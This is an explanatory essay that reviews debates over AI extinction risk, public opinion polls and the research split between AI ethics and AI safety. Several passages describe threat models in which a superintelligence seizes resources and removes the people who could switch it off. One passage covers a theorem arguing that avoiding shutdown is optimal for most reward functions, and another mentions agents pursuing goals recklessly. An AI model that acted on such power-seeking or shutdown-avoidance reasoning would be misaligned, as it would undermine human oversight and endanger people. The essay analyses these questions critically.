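Many critics don't try to show that a catastrophe is very unlikely. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) opens by saying that we needn't wait for a potential catastrophe, because we can see the havoc now. That is a good reason to deal with the havoc, but it isn't evidence about how likely the catastrophe is. Ball comes closer by attacking the experts' reliability. He says that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less trustworthy. If he is right, their estimates should count for less, but he would still need a reason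 to think that the true probability is tiny.

Even a fairly reassuring forecast doesn't meet Price's standard. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports on a project in which AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Those upper bounds are 50,000 and 500,000 times Price's limit.

### If extinction is the expected result

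*The Problem*, first published in 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the control of advanced AI for two decades, calls extinction "the expected outcome" if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. MIRI's research leaders put the chance "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon, so their case for concern doesn't depend on acting on a small probability.

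They argue that an AI able to carry out long projects must keep finding ways around obstacles, much as the chess program Stockfish adapts to its opponent's moves. Developers can train such a system to behave well, but they can't reliably give it particular goals or check which goals it has. Similarly, evolution selected for good nutrition but produced a taste for sugar and fat, which now leads people to eat junk food. A superintelligence with almost any wrong goal would benefit from taking resources and removing the people who might switch it off or build a rival. Tests on weaker systems can't settle how it would behave once it was able to take over.

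If MIRI is right, stopping superintelligence comes before everything else in AI policy, including much of what usually counts as AI safety. MIRI doubts that even a well-funded crash program would find a safe way to align superintelligence, and thinks the work could take several generations of researchers. On this view, an alignment team that gives a company the confidence to continue could be a worse distraction than an audit of hiring software, which would at least help some job applicants.

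MIRI's most urgent proposal is an "off switch", under which governments would track AI hardware, confine advanced AI work to a few monitored sites and agree in advance on how to shut it down. MIRI wants this partly as preparation for a worldwide ban, but says it would also help in non-existential emergencies, such as bots spreading misinformation during an epidemic.

Slowing AI development might reduce present harms more directly. A race between companies can mean less testing before release and less time for workers and courts to adapt. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport rejects the danger that MIRI describes but blames a range of harms on "reckless experiments motivated by the pursuit of superintelligence". He and MIRI could support some of the same restraints for different reasons. They would disagree about a ban, since Newport wants the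 companies to act responsibly and make useful products.

Some people who take the danger seriously also reject MIRI's near certainty. In a discussion of *The Problem* on the forum LessWrong, one critic thought an AI takeover would be about three times less likely if AIs roughly as capable as people existed for three years before superintelligence arrived. A defender of MIRI's position answered that a dragon that takes a decade to grow can still burn down the city, and that whatever its keepers learned while it was small has to work the first time it is strong enough to do so. A third of MIRI's 90% is 30%, which is still an appalling risk. But the critic's scenario would also leave time for safety research, and a ban would no longer be the only sensible priority.

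### The cost of acting

Price's argument is a good reason to assess the danger, which takes money for salaries and computing time, but a much weaker reason to halt AI development. In both of his historical cases, the precaution was easy. The *Titanic*'s captain could have slowed down, and NASA could have waited for a warmer day, so taking the warning seriously differed little from acting on it. MIRI, however, is asking for a delay that might last generations. The NASA official's question about waiting until April was foolish for a shuttle launch, but it is fair to ask MIRI how long it wants people to wait.

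The delay could also lead to deaths. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, expects faster AI to bring medical advances and much greater prosperity to billions of people alive today. According to Barnett, Nick Bostrom argues for accepting such losses because extinction would also prevent more than 10^23 future lives, so even a minuscule reduction in its probability is worth more than saving billions of people. Barnett objects that Bostrom's argument was about dangers that would end all intelligent life on Earth, as a giant asteroid might. An AI that replaced humanity would itself be a form of intelligent life, though that won't reassure people who care about humans in particular.

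Price's aviation standard would also be unworkable as a condition for allowing a new technology. In the earlier example, the critic would have to be 99.9999% sure of the argument to bring the risk down to 1 in 10 million. Hardly anyone can be that sure of anything about a machine that doesn't exist yet. The standard makes sense for deciding when to investigate a risk, but the choice of precaution then has to depend on the findings and the precaution's drawbacks.

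### Speculation without limit

Price's rule faces an objection that philosophers call Pascal's mugging, which is related to the Pascal's wager objection. Under the rule, anyone can demand action by describing a large enough disaster. People can imagine endless disasters, and some call for opposite policies. A ban on advanced AI, for example, might prevent a takeover, or it might leave humanity without the AI it needs to stop a pandemic. Price accepts that the objection is reasonable in general and says that any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. For AI, he replies, the probabilities they give are very far from tiny.

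The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts the reasoning behind those probabilities. In a comment quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he accused the worriers of "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's well-known version of the argument does have six steps: powerful AI agents will become feasible, people will have strong incentives to build them, safe ones will be much harder to build than attractive but misaligned ones, some misaligned ones will seek power over people, humanity will lose all power as a result, and this loss will be an existential catastrophe.

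A chain like this becomes less likely with each step. If every step has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole chain has a 53% chance. At 50% per step, it has a 1.6% chance. But someone who gives every step only a 10% chance still gives the whole chain a one-in-a-million chance, ten times Price's limit. To dismiss the argument, Pinker therefore has to show that particular steps are close to impossible, not just that there are many of them.

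Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calls most of the doom scenarios "preposterous", including the one in which an AI turns human bodies into paperclips. He argues that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can grow without limit, that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answers that each generation of GPT models has been more intelligent than the last in the ordinary sense of the word. In 2022 Pinker guessed that larger models would keep failing at simple arithmetic, but they soon mastered it. An internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

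Alexander wins the argument about capabilities, but a more capable AI need not aim to harm anyone. In his next reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), Pinker ridiculed a scenario Alexander had co-written in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Any scenario that specific is unlikely to come true in every detail. Alexander's estimate of between one in five and one in three covers all the ways AI could cause extinction, so the implausibility of one scenario is little reason to lower it.

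### Would a superintelligence seek that much power?

The philosopher David Thorstad attacks a step that Carlsmith's argument can't do without. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the idea that agents with very different goals would all seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. He finds three claims in it:

1. Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
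2. A wide range of intelligent agents would therefore seek power.
3. They would seek so much of it that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Only the last claim implies an existential catastrophe, and it doesn't follow from the others. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people.

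The best-known formal argument is a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In their model, an agent moves between states of the world, each with a reward. Once the agent is shut down, it stays in one state forever, while an active agent can reach many. If you rearrange the rewards among the states in every possible way, staying active is best at least as often as shutting down. They conclude that avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions, and they conjecture that agents would also tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

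Thorstad replies that we can't learn which rewards an agent will end up with after training by counting shuffles. He could do many terrible things to an old lady crossing the street, but having many options doesn't make him more likely to do one of them. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. By the theorem's logic, most agents would tend to enter it. So either developers have an easy way to make AI safe, or counting options is a poor guide to what a sophisticated agent will do.

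Thorstad is less convincing on how today's models behave. He asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumors to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds. But as MIRI points out, an AI can give the right answers on an ethics test without having human values. The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident suggests this difference matters in practice. The agents pursued a goal recklessly, though they were a long way from trying to disempower humanity.

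Thorstad thinks these doubts could lower the priority of the whole subject. Poverty, global health, climate change and AI's present harms would then become relatively more attractive causes. He notes that governments and donors have given existential risk a great deal of attention, including more than $600 million for the Future of Life Institute, and says they need an equally strong argument to justify it. That is a fair demand of anyone seeking large sums or a worldwide ban. But it doesn't answer Price's challenge, because a flaw in the leading argument for a danger doesn't make the danger negligible. Someone could also use AI to design a pandemic, a risk that doesn't depend on the AI seeking power.

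How much each side has to prove about probability therefore depends on what it wants to do. Critics who would drop existential risk have to show that its probability is negligible, even allowing for their own mistakes, and none of them has. People who want governments to investigate the risk need only show that its probability isn't negligible, and the disagreement among experts is enough to show that. To take money or staff away from work on present harms, they would also have to show that the transfer would make catastrophe noticeably less likely. MIRI has the most to prove, because the worldwide halt it wants would be so costly. A 90% probability of catastrophe would justify the halt if it worked, and a much lower probability might too, but Thorstad's objections leave MIRI's figure without a secure argument.

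## Do warnings of extinction reduce public concern about present harms?

Warnings of extinction probably don't make the public less concerned about AI's present harms. In the best experiments on the question, people who had just read that AI might wipe out humanity were about as worried about bias, misinformation and job losses as people who had read nothing. American polls from after the warnings of September 2026 suggest the same. But worry is easy to express, and although most Americans say they are concerned about AI, hardly any count it among their most important political issues. Stories about extinction could also take space from stories about present harms without changing how worried readers are.

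### Three experiments with headlines

The most direct evidence comes from three online experiments that Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran between February and June 2024 and reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 10,800 people, all but 1,500 of them American, and divided them into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about present harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

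Participants then rated a range of possible outcomes. In Study 1, they judged how likely AI was to cause each one or be capable of causing it, which Hoes and Gilardi call capability. The researchers came to suspect that this question mixed up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. Study 3 measured capability, likelihood and impact.

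Hoes and Gilardi also preregistered 69 hypotheses, meaning they recorded their predictions before collecting the data. A P value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. With so many tests, a few will fall below that threshold by chance, so Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P values upward. The table gives the effect of reading the extinction headlines.

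| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
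| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

People who read the headlines thought AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. In the lower rows, a negative effect means that readers became less concerned about present harms. Six of the seven effects are positive, although only the increase in Study 1 is clearly more than chance.

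The exception is the 0.42-point fall in Study 2, the project's closest result to a distraction effect. Perhaps discrimination seems less serious to people who have just been thinking about the end of the world. But the fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it disappeared in Study 3, which had more participants. The unadjusted P value in Study 3 was 0.45, which implies that the true effect there was between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4. That range excludes a fall as large as the one in Study 2, but not a small one. The two studies also differed in ways that might matter. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British, and each rated one statement of each kind, whereas the participants in Study 3 were all American and rated every statement.

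I would not trust the impact ratings very far in any case.

Participants rated the impact of extinction about the same as that of present harms, which is hard to take literally. They may have been unable to picture the end of humanity, or they may have used the top of the scale for anything serious. The ratings of capability and likelihood are easier to interpret, and participants rated present harms well above existential ones on both. Bias, misinformation and job losses remained their top priorities after they read about extinction.

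Hoes announced the result on social media by contrasting current threats with "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* objects to the phrase but points out that any bias it reveals would have favored the opposite finding, and concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. Her version fits the data better. The experiments give little sign that one worry reduces the other, but they don't reliably show that one increases the other.

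The experiments also leave out most of the ways a distraction might work. Participants read five headlines in one sitting, and months of coverage could have a different effect. More importantly, the control group saw no stories, so the experiments can't show what happens when stories about extinction displace stories about present harms. Ratings by members of the public also can't show how legislators divide their time. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to sign a petition or judge AI policies, which is a little closer to politics, but they used the ratings to test the distraction hypothesis.

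### Is there a finite pool of worry?

Psychologists were discussing a more general version of the distraction hypothesis long before ChatGPT. Elke Weber, who studies how people perceive climate change, called it the finite pool of worry. It holds that people have a limited capacity for worry, so when they worry more about one danger, they worry less about others. The idea seemed to explain why Americans became less concerned about climate change during the recession after the 2008 financial crisis, though climate change was also becoming a more partisan issue then.

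The COVID-19 pandemic provided a better test. In 2023 Weber, Matthew Sisco and colleagues reported that people who became more worried about the virus tended to become more worried about the climate too. But on Twitter, discussion of climate change declined as discussion of the pandemic grew. If concerns about AI follow the same pattern, warnings of extinction could leave people just as worried about biased software but with fewer occasions to read or talk about it.

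People can hold many worries about technology at once. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* found that 84% of Americans were concerned about misinformation, 83% about privacy, 79% about children's development and 76% about government surveillance, but only 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race. Because a respondent can tick "very concerned" for every item, these figures can't show how an increase in one worry affects the others.

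Rankings of fears can't show whether concern about one risk reduces concern about another, because when one fear moves up a list, another has to move down, even if nobody has become less afraid of it. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (October 2026) reported on a Chapman University survey in which Americans were more afraid of AI's effects on politics and the economy than of climate change or cyberterrorism. AI's place above climate change in that survey isn't evidence that people have a finite pool of worry.

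### What people searched for in 2023

Search data measure attention more directly than surveys do. Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and places himself closer to AI safety than to AI ethics, used Google data to study the surge in coverage of extinction risk in spring 2023. People searched for prominent critics, such as Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, about as often during and after that spring as before, and in some cases more often. Searches for "AI ethics" rose by 1.0 standard deviation (a measure of how much a series usually varies) and those for "algorithmic bias" by 0.5, while searches for autonomous weapons fell by 0.5.

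Grunewald tried to allow for the general surge of interest in AI after ChatGPT with a simple causal model:

1. General interest in AI affects searches about extinction.
2. General interest in AI also affects searches about a present harm.
3. Searches about extinction may have an effect of their own on searches about the present harm.

Grunewald adjusted for general interest to estimate the effect of interest in extinction separately. When interest in extinction rose by one standard deviation, searches for copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 0.4. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3, with an interval from 0.1 to 0.5. Grunewald calls these effects relatively weak, since 0.3 standard deviations is about the distance from the 50th to the 62nd percentile. He found a slightly larger increase for Bender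 and a small decrease for "AI ethics", but couldn't distinguish the effect from zero for most other topics.

The model works only if nothing else influences both kinds of search, and Grunewald accepts that something probably does. For example, a celebrity's copyright lawsuit could prompt people to search for copyright and also push AI extinction out of the news that week. The model's estimates would then wrongly suggest that interest in extinction reduces interest in copyright. Copyright searches also cover much more than AI. One of Grunewald's checks gives another reason for caution about the small estimates. Interest in extinction appeared to increase searches for Bostrom and Tegmark, as expected, but to decrease searches for Paul Christiano, another well-known AI safety researcher.

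Grunewald also found that people who warn about present harms gained Twitter followers at least as quickly during the extinction coverage as before it. Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan all had sudden jumps in followers. Perhaps the dispute helped them, because journalists writing about extinction need someone who disagrees. In that case the two kinds of warning would complement each other, though people who follow a critic may learn more about the dispute than about biased software.

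Foundation grants showed no collapse in support either. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation awarded the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. It gave Gebru's institute $1.1 million over two years, compared with an earlier $1 million over three years. However, foundations can take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may have been well under way before the warnings. Grunewald's evidence is mainly useful for rebutting the strongest predictions of 2023, that warnings of extinction would quickly drive critics out of public view.

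### The warnings of September 2026

Coxon's resignation and the statements that followed reached far more people than any experiment could. The best way to check whether they distracted the public from present harms is to compare answers to the same poll question before and after. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that in March 2026, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac University's pollsters that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points in a year. The figure was 53% in the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September. The two-point difference is within the sampling error of polls this size.

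In the same September poll, 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. So concern about daily life stayed roughly level during weeks of heavy news coverage of extinction and machines escaping control. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. The 52% weren't necessarily thinking of present harms, because someone could also use AI to cause a catastrophe.

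The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the "more harm than good" question is broad, and a person who fears extinction might answer yes for that reason alone. Second, the comparison has no control group, so bad news about jobs could have raised concern about everyday harms over those six months while the warnings lowered it, leaving the total unchanged.

Worry about work had been growing before Coxon spoke. Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* reports that 70% of respondents to the March poll expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% a year earlier, and 30% feared for their own jobs, up from 21%. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, reported that voters in an April Fox News poll thought, by 63% to 13%, that AI hurt privacy more than it helped. Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S.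 are increasingly wary of AI*, described rising concern among young adults in August. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, published a week after the resignation, reported Gallup figures showing that 27% of workers feared technology would make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. On 18 September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans were still worried about losing work to AI, and also about AI models harming people on their own initiative.

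It is harder to tell how much the warnings increased fear of extinction, because pollsters ask about it in such different ways:

- In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned.
- In October 2025, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, in a Yahoo News survey that SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) recounts.
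- Between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% of registered voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, according to Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.
- Between 13 and 15 September 2026, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, in a Politico poll covered by The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

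The May question asked whether extinction was likely, while the September question asked whether the risk was moderate, which is much easier to agree with. A person who puts the chance at 10% could reasonably say no in May and yes in September. So although the last figure is more than double the one before it, fear of extinction may not have grown that much over the summer.

YouGov's comparison over time is more informative. In *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, YouGov reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. A Pew survey from June 2026 found Democrats more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact on jobs. If a growing fear of extinction crowded out other worries, liberals should have become relatively less worried about AI's other effects.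 In Pew's overall figures, cited in Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026), 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious after the warnings.

Politics may explain much of this. Trump promotes AI and dismisses the warnings, so his opponents have a reason to distrust the technology in general. Worries would still be spreading from one AI issue to another, even if arguments about superintelligence had little to do with it.

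Finding out whether newspapers dropped stories about present harms in September would take a count of articles before and after the resignation, preferably with an estimate of how many would have appeared if it hadn't happened. None of these polls can settle the question, because the public's concern could hold steady for weeks based on what people already knew, even if reporters had stopped finding new cases.

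### Concern without priority

Very few people who fear AI rank it among their top political concerns. In the survey that Jain describes, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but still left AI out of their top two. Some of them may think politicians can do nothing about it, and others may have more immediate worries, such as the price of groceries. Because so few voters prioritize AI at all, concern about extinction and concern about present harms can take little political priority from each other. Both compete mainly with issues such as war and unemployment.

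*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,063 Americans, conducted on 20 and 21 October 2025, on which messages about AI would move them to act. It tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents respondents from rating every message as very important.

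Respondents found messages about jobs most persuasive, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Wording mattered for some themes. Mental health scored poorly largely because of one message about an AI therapist that left its user doubting reality. Respondents picked the theme's other messages as most persuasive about as often as they picked them as least persuasive.

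Although Trippenbach and colleagues want to prevent extinction, they advise campaigners to start with jobs and children. They hope the resulting demand for safety tests and audits will also help prevent catastrophe, but warn that a campaign could end with something as limited as an age restriction on chatbots. If they are right about what persuades people, a group that spends a fixed advertising budget on extinction loses support it could have won by talking about work, regardless of how worried the public becomes.

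They offer three psychological reasons for the weak response to extinction: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that these explanations apply to AI. The survey also measured which messages people preferred, and those may not be the messages that would make them write to Congress. It came almost a year before Coxon's resignation. In the Politico poll, 48% of Americans wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted to continue. About half thought the industry leaders' warnings were sincere, while 26% saw them as marketing. Warnings of extinction may persuade more people now than they did in 2025, though supporting a pause in a poll still takes less effort than campaigning for one.

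Some of the search data that Trippenbach and colleagues collected even suggests that present harms can draw attention to extinction. In August 2025, news coverage of the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, greatly increased searches about AI and suicide. Searches for "AI extinction" rose at the same time, as did searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero through the 2023 pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit.

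## Have researchers split over which risks to study?

Yes, but researchers in AI ethics and AI safety ignore each other far more often than they argue. In a sample of more than 3,500 papers, fewer than one in a hundred attacked the other field. The split also doesn't match the public quarrel very well, because most conference papers on AI safety have little to do with extinction and the two fields study many of the same problems.

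Some division of labor was always likely, because researchers' time is limited even if the public's capacity for worry isn't.

### Who writes papers with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured the split by looking at who wrote papers together. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking" and "existential risk", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias" and "facial recognition". They then used a language model to discard papers mainly about something else, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

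Roytburg and Miller labeled a paper pure safety if it matched only safety search terms, pure ethics if it matched only ethics terms, and mixed otherwise. There were 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. They labeled authors in the same way, using all of each author's papers.

They then built a network linking any two people who had written a paper together, leaving out authors with only one paper. Homophily, the share of links that join two people from the same group, was 83.1%. It would be about 50% if people chose co-authors at random from two groups of similar size.

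That is a big difference, but the method probably exaggerates it. When two people write a paper together, its terms count toward both of their labels, which makes them more likely to get the same label whatever else they work on. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by randomly shuffling the labels among authors. Shuffling removes both this similarity and any real preference for one's own field, so the check can't distinguish between them.

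The mixed authors, who make up 2,328 of the 4,564 people in the network (51%), are a bigger problem. Every collaboration across the divide involves a mixed author, because a paper written by a pure safety author and a pure ethics author would have made at least one of them mixed. The homophily figure therefore depends heavily on how the calculation treats mixed authors, which the paper doesn't explain. Some of them may not work across the fields. The safety terms include words as general as "testing" and "validation", so a study of biased hiring software could count as partly about safety because it mentions validating a result.

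The paper's other main finding is that most links between the two fields run through a few connectors. Its abstract attributes over 85% of these links to 5% of papers, though the detailed results are about authors. Roytburg and Miller found the shortest chains of co-authors between people in safety and people in ethics, and the best-connected 5% of authors appeared in 88.1% of them. With the labels shuffled, the top 5% still appeared in 86.4%. Nearly all of this concentration therefore comes from the shape of the network, in which a few prolific people have worked with many others. *What holds AI safety together?*, an analysis of 200 papers, found the same pattern within AI safety, where a small group of researchers with several affiliations connects the field.

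Distances in the network also make the two fields look less like opposing camps. Chains of up to five links connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with the 21.5% that Roytburg and Miller would expect if the field labels made no difference to who was connected. However, such chains connect 23.6% of pairs within safety and only 15.0% within ethics, so people in ethics are slightly less likely to be connected this way to each other than to people in safety.

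Researchers have separated, as they usually do in specialized fields, but the 83.1% figure is a poor guide to how much. A co-author network also can't show whether researchers read and use work by people they never write with.

### Silence and confrontation

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at what papers say about the other field. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 AI safety papers, many of them from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna then scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement is how directly a paper deals with the other field's positions, and integration is how far it brings the two fields' ideas together. Counting 3 and 4 as high gives four modes:

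| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 (95.4%) | A statistical test of whether a ranking is fair |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 | A public deliberation exercise to decide how a language model should behave |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | Prunkl and Whittlestone's critique of "near-term" and "long-term" |
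| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | An argument that fears of losing control are premature because AI often doesn't work |

Confrontation can expose whose evidence a field treats as authoritative, but it can also turn into attacks on people's motives. Coexistence lets both groups share a conference or appear united to regulators, but they may never discuss how their concerns fit together. Critical bridging means stating disagreements openly while working on problems that both sides recognize. Disengagement lets people get on with technical work but leaves their stereotypes of the other field unexamined.

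Few papers in either field engage with the other, and those that do differ by field. Ethics papers were over four times as likely to be confrontational, at 1.48% against 0.34%. Safety papers were about twice as likely to fall under coexistence and also more likely to attempt bridging. They also mentioned the other field more often, in 40% of papers compared with 25% for ethics, but usually only in passing. One likely reason is that researchers who believe the distraction hypothesis have a motive to criticize work on extinction, while those who fear extinction lose nothing by mentioning fairness politely.

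Even in ethics, confrontation is very rare. Across both fields, there were about 105 disengaged papers for every confrontational one. Open disputes happen mostly outside research papers. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) finds them on social media, at conferences, in the press and in public wagers between researchers. Anyone who knows the two fields only from these exchanges will overestimate how much of each field's research is about the other.

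The word "disengagement" is misleading here. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to engage, but any paper that scores low on both scales is counted as disengaged. Someone who studies how robots handle noisy sensors has no particular reason to discuss racial bias, and leaving it out isn't a refusal. The 95.4% therefore includes many papers that are just specialized.

Using a language model to sort the papers adds some uncertainty. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves and measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was initially 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's explanations and changed their own scores where they were convinced, so the later figures aren't an independent check. They also reviewed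 only 100 of the papers that the model had labeled disengaged. If the model misclassified 3% of all the papers it labeled disengaged, about 100 more papers would belong in the other modes, which now contain 163. The large majority of papers would still be disengaged, but the counts for the rare modes, and perhaps the differences between the fields, could change considerably.

### What each field studies

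Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also compared the subjects of the papers. These risks appear almost entirely in AI ethics:

- racial disparities, injustice and facial recognition;
- automated decisions that people have no way to challenge;
- software that manages and monitors workers;
- data collection without consent;
- unequal effects on the climate and environment.

These appear almost entirely in AI safety:

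- catastrophic risks and AI systems that improve themselves;
- systems that develop goals of their own during training;
- agents that take dangerous actions while learning, or that collude with each other;
- outsiders who tamper with the rewards a system learns from;
- written reasoning that doesn't reflect how a model reached its answer.

The shared problems are more surprising, because the fields often approach them with different questions:

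| Shared problem | Question in AI ethics | Question in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining AI decisions | Can the person affected understand the decision and act on it? | What is happening inside the model, and can people monitor and control it? |
| Flawed tests | Do they measure fair outcomes? | Do they reveal misuse or dangerous abilities? |
| Weak governance | Who is liable for harm? | Is the system reliable throughout its life? |
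| Undisclosed training data | Did the developer use copyrighted or illegal material? | What has the model memorized, and how well does it generalize? |
| Conditions that change after training | Does the system stay fair? | Does it keep working? |

Both fields also study malicious use, including jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions. They overlap most directly on how to give AI systems human values. Safety researchers have methods for training a model on people's preferences, and ethics researchers ask whose preferences those should be. About a third of the bridging and confrontational papers dealt with moral reasoning as a remedy, compared with a tenth of the disengaged ones. None of the bridging or confrontational papers addressed making models robust against attacks and unusual inputs, but a fifth of the disengaged papers did.

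Neither field concentrates on the harms that dominate public debate. The previous section's survey found that messages about jobs were the most persuasive, yet Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assigned only 15 papers to the category for falling wages, job displacement and mass unemployment, compared with 843 for bias in automated decisions. Economists study jobs in their own journals, but an assessor who relied on these two fields would find little on the subject.

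Most AI safety papers are not about catastrophe. For *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Serena Oduro used language models to sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences, and confirmed 2,182 as AI safety papers. Of these, 72% were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or training models to behave as intended. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about controlling untrustworthy AI, scheming, tests for dangerous abilities, or biological risks. The true share is probably higher, because safety researchers publish much of their newest work outside conferences, and interpretability research may help to prevent a catastrophe. Still, growth in the number of safety papers doesn't mean that research on extinction is growing at the same rate.

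Silva's counts are also relevant to the distraction hypothesis. Safety grew from 0.5% of all papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when it overtook ethics. Ethics stayed between 5% and 7% throughout, and its yearly total rose from 318 papers to 1,213, so research on present harms didn't collapse as safety research grew. However, the share of ethics papers fell to 4.2% at the general machine-learning and language conferences, and ethics might have grown faster if safety hadn't become so popular.

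### How the split affects daily work

In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. They asked about research that collects evidence directly from people, through interviews, surveys, experiments or fieldwork. Technical researchers, who build and test models, collaborated with other disciplines less than social scientists and governance researchers did. Technical researchers also valued studies of people less than social scientists did, though they still tended to prefer such studies for serious harms already happening.

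Money and time explain part of the gap between the research people value and the research they do. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs under $1,000. The same interviewee described a colleague who was running a large study of people but wanted to go back to building benchmarks (standard tests for models), because a few months' work produces a good result. Another interviewee lost a grant and had to abandon a study of how people interact with AI, which was estimated to cost $300,000. Lack of time was the most serious barrier in the survey, followed by lack of funding and difficulty finding participants.

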